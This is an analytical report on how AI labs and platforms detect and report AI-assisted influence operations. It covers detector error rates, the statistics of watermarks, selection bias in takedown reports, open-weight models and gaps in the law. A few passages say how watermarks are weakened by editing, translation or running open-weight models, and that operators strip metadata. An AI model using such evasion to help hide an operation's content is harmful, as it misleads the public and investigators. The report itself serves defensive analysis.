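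There is no evidence that removing em-dashes helped any of these operators. Many people use em-dashes, so they were never a good test. OpenAI named Nine—emdash Line partly after the em-dashes in its posts, but says the accounts were easy to identify because they used recycled material, stock photos and default account names. Philstar, a Philippine news site, independently found some of the accounts on X.

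### Detectors and watermarks on short posts

None of the 27 descriptions includes a test of an AI-text detector or a watermark, so they don't show how reliable these tools are on social media posts. Meta's claim about forensic analysis concerned AI video, not text. Short posts are probably difficult to check, though how difficult depends on the tool.

An AI-text detector estimates from the wording alone whether a model wrote a text. Suppose one catches 90% of AI-written comments and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. If 200 of the 10,000 comments under a video come from an operator's model and people wrote the rest, the detector will flag 180 of the operator's comments and 196 human ones. Just over half of the flagged comments would therefore be written by people, even though the detector wrongly flags only 2% of human comments. A more accurate detector would make fewer such mistakes, but it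 still couldn't distinguish an operator from an ordinary user who had a model translate or polish a comment.

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the developer builds into a model's output. In one design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves, and the model slightly favours one of them. Whoever has the key can count the favoured words. A person, who doesn't know the key, will use favoured words about half the time. The chance that at least k of a person's n words are favoured is:

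P = Σ C(n, j) / 2ⁿ, for j from k to n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j words out of n. If the watermark typically makes 70% of the words favoured, the chance that a person's text looks at least as suspicious falls quickly with length:

| Length of text | Favoured words | Chance that a person's text has at least as many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 7 | 17% |
| 30 words | 21 | 2.1% |
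| 300 words | 210 | Less than one in a billion |

High Five, the Philippine operation, mostly posted comments of ten words or fewer. This watermark would be nearly useless on a single comment that short. But investigators who already suspected 30 accounts because of their behaviour could combine one comment from each and test up to 300 words together. A watermark or a detector could therefore be much better at confirming a suspicion than at finding an operation.

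This would work only if the developer had added a watermark and the investigators had access to the key. Heavy editing or translation by another model can weaken the watermark, and an operator who runs an open-weight model can usually avoid watermarking altogether.

Provenance labels, which record how a file was made, can travel with an image or a video, but a comment pasted into a text box has no file to carry them. Anthropic also found operators who removed metadata before delivering their content. The Pixiv cartoons kept their AI labels, but the labels didn't identify who was behind the campaign, and many artists on the site label their work honestly.

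Even a perfect AI-text detector would miss the deception in some operations. According to Antoniuk, the Social Research Center's employees apparently produced much of its material themselves, so a detector would have correctly classified it as human writing.

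## What the reports leave out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta described 26 operations in six reports between October 2025 and September 2026. Outsiders don't know how many other operations nobody caught, or how many a company caught but didn't report, so they can't tell whether the 26 are typical.

### Caught, recognised and chosen

An operation appears in a report as AI-assisted only if it gets caught, investigators recognise that it used AI, and the company chooses to include it. Any of these steps can become more likely even if operators don't change what they do.

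Anthropic says the cases it chose for its September 2026 report are the most notable and novel activity it has found and "aren't typical misuse". Meta gives a similar warning about its analysis of hackers' prompts, writing that "what we observe is shaped by where and how we look". It doesn't repeat the warning in its chapter on influence operations, where it calls the near-universal use of AI a "meaningful shift" from a year earlier.

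Takedown reports can show AI use rising even when it hasn't changed. Suppose 100 operations are active in each of two years, and 60 of them use AI each year. In the second year, an AI lab starts sending tips to a platform, so the platform catches more of the operations that use AI but no more of the others. Its investigators also get better at recognising AI content, so they identify AI use in more of the operations they catch.

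| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Active operations | 100 | 100 |
| Operations that use AI | 60 | 60 |
| AI users caught | 12 (20%) | 30 (50%) |
| Others caught | 8 (20%) | 8 (20%) |
| AI users recognised as such | 6 (50% of those caught) | 27 (90% of those caught) |
| Reported share that use AI | 6 of 20 (30%) | 27 of 38 (71%) |

The share of reported operations that use AI more than doubles, even though the number of operations using AI stays the same. If the platform published only its ten most novel cases, all ten might involve AI.

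The labs publish more than they used to, and OpenAI now sends tips to Meta. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, listed one misuse report from Anthropic in *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) and three in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Operators very probably use AI more than they did, but because reporting has also increased, the reports can't show how much more. The reports could even understate the increase if operators are moving to models that no lab can observe.

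### The missing denominators

None of the six reports gives the number of accounts the company examined, the share of its bans that were mistakes, or an estimate of how many operations it missed. Without the number of accounts examined, readers can't tell whether operators are rare among a lab's users or the lab looked at only a few accounts.

A translator or campaign consultant whom a lab banned by mistake would not appear in a threat report either. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many appeals it processes. These totals cover every kind of violation, so readers can learn little from them about influence operations.

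Meta publishes error figures for ordinary moderation but gives no comparable figure for influence networks. In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced in a quarter. If people posted 200 billion items, 0.1% would be 200 million mistakes. Because the percentage is based on everything people posted, it doesn't show what share of Meta's removals were wrong.

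In the same report, Meta estimates how often people see certain kinds of harmful content. Violent and graphic content, for example, made up about 0.15% of views on Facebook. These estimates rely on reviewers labelling samples, which would be much harder to do for influence operations. A reviewer can recognise violence in a single picture, but an invented Armenian student's post may look exactly like one by a real student.

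There are other ways to estimate what a company misses. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and then seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose Meta finds 20 networks and outside researchers, working separately, find 15, of which six are also on Meta's list. Meta then caught 6 of the researchers' 15, or 40%. If it caught 40% of all networks, the total number is about:

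N = (20 × 15) / 6 = 50

This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, which they would not be if the searchers shared tips. Both searchers would probably also find careless networks most easily, which would make the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. An estimate that is probably too low would still be more informative than none.

Researchers can also plant fakes themselves, so that they know how many there should be. In one experiment for NATO StratCom COE's *Social Media Manipulation*, researchers bought fake comments on advertisements. After 72 hours, Instagram had let through 340% of the expected number, X about 25%, YouTube about 21% and TikTok none. Some of these differences may reflect the sellers rather than the platforms' defences, and buying comments is much simpler than running a network of personas. But this kind of test could provide a known total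 against which to judge the platforms' claims about detection.

### Open-weight models

When operators run an open-weight model themselves, as CopyCop's did, no lab sees their prompts. Bans may push more operators to do this. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that the company had seen people switch to open-source models after its safeguards or bans caused them too much trouble. Mali's government ended up running its surveillance platform locally with other models, and influence operators have the same option. If enough of them switch, a lab will see fewer operations and could mistake the drop for success.

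Operators might not lose much by switching. Anthropic found no influence operators using Fable or Mythos, its most capable model classes. All nine cases involved the older Haiku, Sonnet and Opus classes. Cost or stronger safeguards may have kept the operators from using the newer models, but they evidently could manage without them.

Who can see an operator's prompts depends on where the model runs. DeepSeek can read the prompts people send to its own chatbot, and sometimes another lab can too. According to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and Moonshot, another Chinese lab, of secretly forwarding their customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as their own. As a result, Anthropic could see material from a user probably affiliated with the Chinese military, who apparently did not know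 that Claude was involved. Anthropic also found fraudsters who sold discounted access to Claude but sent the requests to a different model. An operator's own notes may therefore be wrong about which model they used.

No such accident helps when operators run a model on their own computers, and nobody knows what share of operations do.

### Companies that don't publish cases

Of the nine AI companies in its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute credits only OpenAI and Anthropic with regular misuse reports. For Google it lists just the January 2025 study, overlooking the series that followed. The index can evidently miss things, so "no information found" is weaker evidence of silence than it sounds. Still, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral have no known series of threat reports. Among the platforms, the record is mixed:

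| Company | Public reporting on influence operations | Role in the known cases |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | No regular reports; has not said whether it will publish any on misuse | Grok appears only in tests of chatbots' answers |
| DeepSeek | None found; must report to the Chinese authorities | A Chinese police user described experiments with its model |
| Mistral | None found | Its model appears only in tests of chatbots' answers |
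| X | No regular case reports; announced a Chinese bot farm in August 2026 | Operators used it in most of the labs' cases |
| TikTok | Monthly disclosures | Stop News and High Five had channels there |
| Telegram | No known case reports | Rybar's largest audience, and most of the Burke Institute network's |

Chinese law requires DeepSeek to act on illegal content and misuse, and to inform the authorities. This doesn't help the public, and the authorities decide what counts as illegal. DeepSeek seems unlikely, for example, to publish a report on influence operations run by the Chinese police.

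xAI and X have the same owner, and people use xAI's Grok chatbot on X itself. Like Google, they could in principle follow an operator from the prompt to the post. They publish neither half of that regularly.

TikTok shows that a platform can disclose more. In May 2024, The Boston Globe (2024) reported that TikTok would publish its takedowns separately and sooner after each action. TikTok (2025) mentioned its monthly disclosures in a report under the EU's disinformation code. NATO StratCom COE called TikTok the only platform that published detailed information on covert operations during its test period. That seems unfair to Meta in general, though Meta paused its quarterly reports after May 2025 until December.

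When OpenAI exposes an operation, headlines connect ChatGPT with Russia or China. A lab that reports nothing avoids this publicity. The number of known cases for each model mostly reflects which companies look for misuse and publish what they find, so it is poor evidence that operators prefer ChatGPT and Claude and hardly use Grok.

### Domestic operators and Western governments

At least 17 of the 26 operations involved people who were in Russia, China or Iran, or who probably worked for someone there. Only two, in Bangladesh and Kenya, were purely domestic. The three companies attributed none of the 26 to a Western government and named no paying client in any commercial case.

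Other sources suggest that domestic operations are more common than this. The Boston Globe reported that most of the covert operations TikTok exposed in the first months of 2024 came from the same country as their audience. Meta called the Pakistani military's network "domestic" in its integrity report. Google's bulletins also cover a lot of political activity unrelated to Russia, China or Iran. In April 2026, Google removed 13 YouTube channels linked to Argentina that supported a candidate in Colombia's presidential election, and another 110 linked to Chile that supported one candidate and criticised another. Google did not name the candidates or the operators.

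Part of the difference probably comes from how labs find suspects. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so an Iranian propagandist has to use a VPN and a foreign phone number to get access. An American consultant who asks for 50 comments supporting a Senate candidate can log in from an office in Ohio, and the request looks like ordinary campaign work. The deception becomes visible only if the comments appear under false names. Labs may therefore find domestic operators harder to recognise, even if they look for them just as carefully.

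Commercial interests could also affect which cases labs report, since American labs have sold their models to the US government and need its goodwill. There is no evidence that a lab has suppressed a case for this reason, but outsiders would have no way of knowing.

Meta's August report includes three possible counterexamples, though none is clear-cut. The network in France and Spain is a weak one because Meta thinks its freelancers were working for Russians. The Israeli network was a business that probably served several clients, so its location doesn't show who wanted the campaigns. The Ukrainian and Bulgarian network is the strongest of the three. It supported Ukraine's military and attacked politicians it considered pro-Russian, a cause many Western governments share, and Meta still removed its 88 accounts. But Meta linked them to a Ukrainian expatriate, not to a government.

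Meta's older reports have stronger counterexamples. Meta removed Myanmar military officials in 2018, and in December 2020 it reported a joint case on France and Russia, linking the French part to people associated with the French military. In November 2022, it reported a network linked to people associated with the US military, three months after Graphika and Stanford researchers had described much of the same activity. So an American company can publish such findings, at least when outsiders already know about them. The absence of similar cases since 2025 could mean that Western governments run fewer covert campaigns, hide them better or get less scrutiny.

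### Views and beliefs

Neither the reports' counts nor their Breakout Scale ratings measure whether an operation changed anyone's mind. This is especially hard for labs to find out, since Anthropic says it can no longer see an operation once it is live.

A platform could do better, because it knows which users saw each post and could survey them alongside users who didn't. But the two groups would differ in other ways. Someone who follows anti-immigration Pages is more likely both to see a fake account's post about "Islamization" and to have agreed with it already. A randomised experiment would solve this, but the platform would have to leave a hostile operation running while it measured the effect, which would be hard to justify.

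Outside researchers can study the effects of an influence operation when a platform shares data on it, as Twitter did by publicly identifying the Russian accounts that had targeted the 2016 election. In a 2023 study in Nature Communications, which predates the current models, Eady and colleagues combined data on those accounts with a survey of about 1,500 American Twitter users. Just 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and the researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

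AI companies have published little research of this kind. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability by five leading companies and six American universities. They found that the companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while significant gaps remained in research on misinformation and persuasive features in deployed models. Their sample covers papers only up to March 2025.

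### Who can check the reports

Outside checks matter most when a company has a stake in the subject, as OpenAI did when it reported on posts against data centres. The companies share some data for these checks. Meta puts technical indicators on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data. Anthropic published a sample of the French agency's 70 fake news sites and said the full list was available separately. Researchers can use a list of domains to look for shared hosting or find sites the company missed. But once a platform removes an account, outsiders usually can't read its posts unless someone saved them.

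Outside researchers have fewer resources than they used to. Twitter ended free access to its data for researchers in 2023. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers had used to see how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, requires an application and excludes most commercial newsrooms. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which had analysed many of the platforms' takedowns, lost most of its staff in 2024.

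The US government has closed or cut most of its units for foreign influence over the same period:

- The State Department's Global Engagement Center closed in December 2024, after Congress did not renew its mandate.
- Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025.
- Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the Global Engagement Center's successor in April 2025, accusing it of having censored Americans.
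- Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced in August 2025 that the Foreign Malign Influence Center would lose most of its separate role, calling it redundant.

These units had failings, and critics had reason to worry about officials who discussed Americans' posts with platforms. But the units could check a company's attribution against intercepted messages or bank records, which no university can do. In 2024, for instance, the Justice Department published internal documents from the Social Design Agency that confirmed much of what Meta had reported about Doppelganger. Some of this work continues in Europe, for example at VIGINUM, which helped correct OpenAI's rating of Stop News.

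### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outsiders more rights than American law does. Its strictest rules apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess each year how their services could harm elections, including through fake accounts, and pay for independent audits. They must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is. But the law doesn't require them to describe the individual influence networks they remove.

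Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can request a large platform's internal data to study risks in the EU. This access could be very useful for studying a network like Doppelganger, but probably much less so for No Bell, whose audience was in Africa. The European Commission has started enforcement, fining X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. As far as is known, Telegram has avoided the strictest rules, having reported about 41 million EU users in 2024.

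The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks AI labs that sign it to report serious incidents to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. A small network of fake accounts would probably not count as a serious incident, and any report would go to regulators rather than the public.

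Laws in California and New York require labs to report four kinds of critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer in a dangerous way, but an ordinary influence operation is not one of them. OpenAI also told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. Its reports on influence operations are therefore essentially voluntary, and it could stop publishing them.

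### Reasons to keep details back

Some secrecy is justified. A lab's evidence consists of private conversations, and the lab may have banned somebody by mistake. Publishing a name could also expose a low-level employee, or a person who didn't know who they were working for, such as the researchers at Dark Clark's front organisation. Privacy law limits what companies can release, and the police may ask them not to disrupt an investigation.

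Operators can also learn from the reports. If Anthropic explained exactly which pattern exposed the Bangladeshi operator, the next operator could quickly learn to avoid that pattern.

These arguments apply mainly to individual cases and are much weaker for totals. If a lab reported that it examined 20,000 accounts last year and reversed 3% of its bans on appeal, an operator would learn almost nothing from it. Companies may also withhold such numbers because a low figure would suggest that they hardly look, or because a high one would alarm the public.

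### What better reports would contain

Brandt argues that regular threat reports from AI labs would create a public record, give researchers and journalists leads, and help other companies act. But publishing regularly would not fix the selection problem by itself, because a lab could still report only its most interesting cases each month. A yearly table of everything the lab banned for influence operations, including the cases it didn't write up, would help more. It could list each case's country of origin, whether it was domestic, and how many users appealed.

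Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) describes Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. The analysis has no figure for the accounts Anthropic missed, but it covers far more than a handful of striking cases. Labs could apply the same approach to influence operations and add a randomly chosen case or two to each report.

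For individual cases, the companies could agree on a standard record with:

- the dates of the first known activity, the first lead and the ban
- the kind of lead, such as a tip or automated detection, without the exact method
- how many outputs the lab checked online and how many it matched to posts
- the evidence for the attribution and how confident the company is
- a shared identifier, so that readers can tell when two companies describe the same operation

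The reports can leave unclear whether two companies are describing the same operation. Around the Philippine midterm elections of May 2025, TikTok shut down three covert networks that favoured certain politicians, according to the South China Morning Post's *TikTok shuts down ‘covert influence networks’ targeting Philippines midterm elections*. A month later, OpenAI reported on High Five, an operation that had used dozens of TikTok accounts to praise the Philippine president. Anyone counting operations from the companies' reports has to guess whether High Five was one of TikTok's three networks or a fourth.

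Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members have agreed to share information on threats. The agreement focuses on dangers such as biological weapons and advanced hacking, so it may not cover most influence operations. The members could extend it to these operations and invite xAI and Mistral to join.

Platforms could also keep removed posts for researchers, as Twitter once did, with dates and view counts but without private messages. A delay of six months or a year would protect most investigations. A university or regulator should choose who gets access, because a company could exclude its critics. If an operation used a lab's model, the lab could mark which posts matched the model's output. Researchers could then compare AI-written posts with others from the same accounts, a comparison OpenAI did not make for Fish Food.
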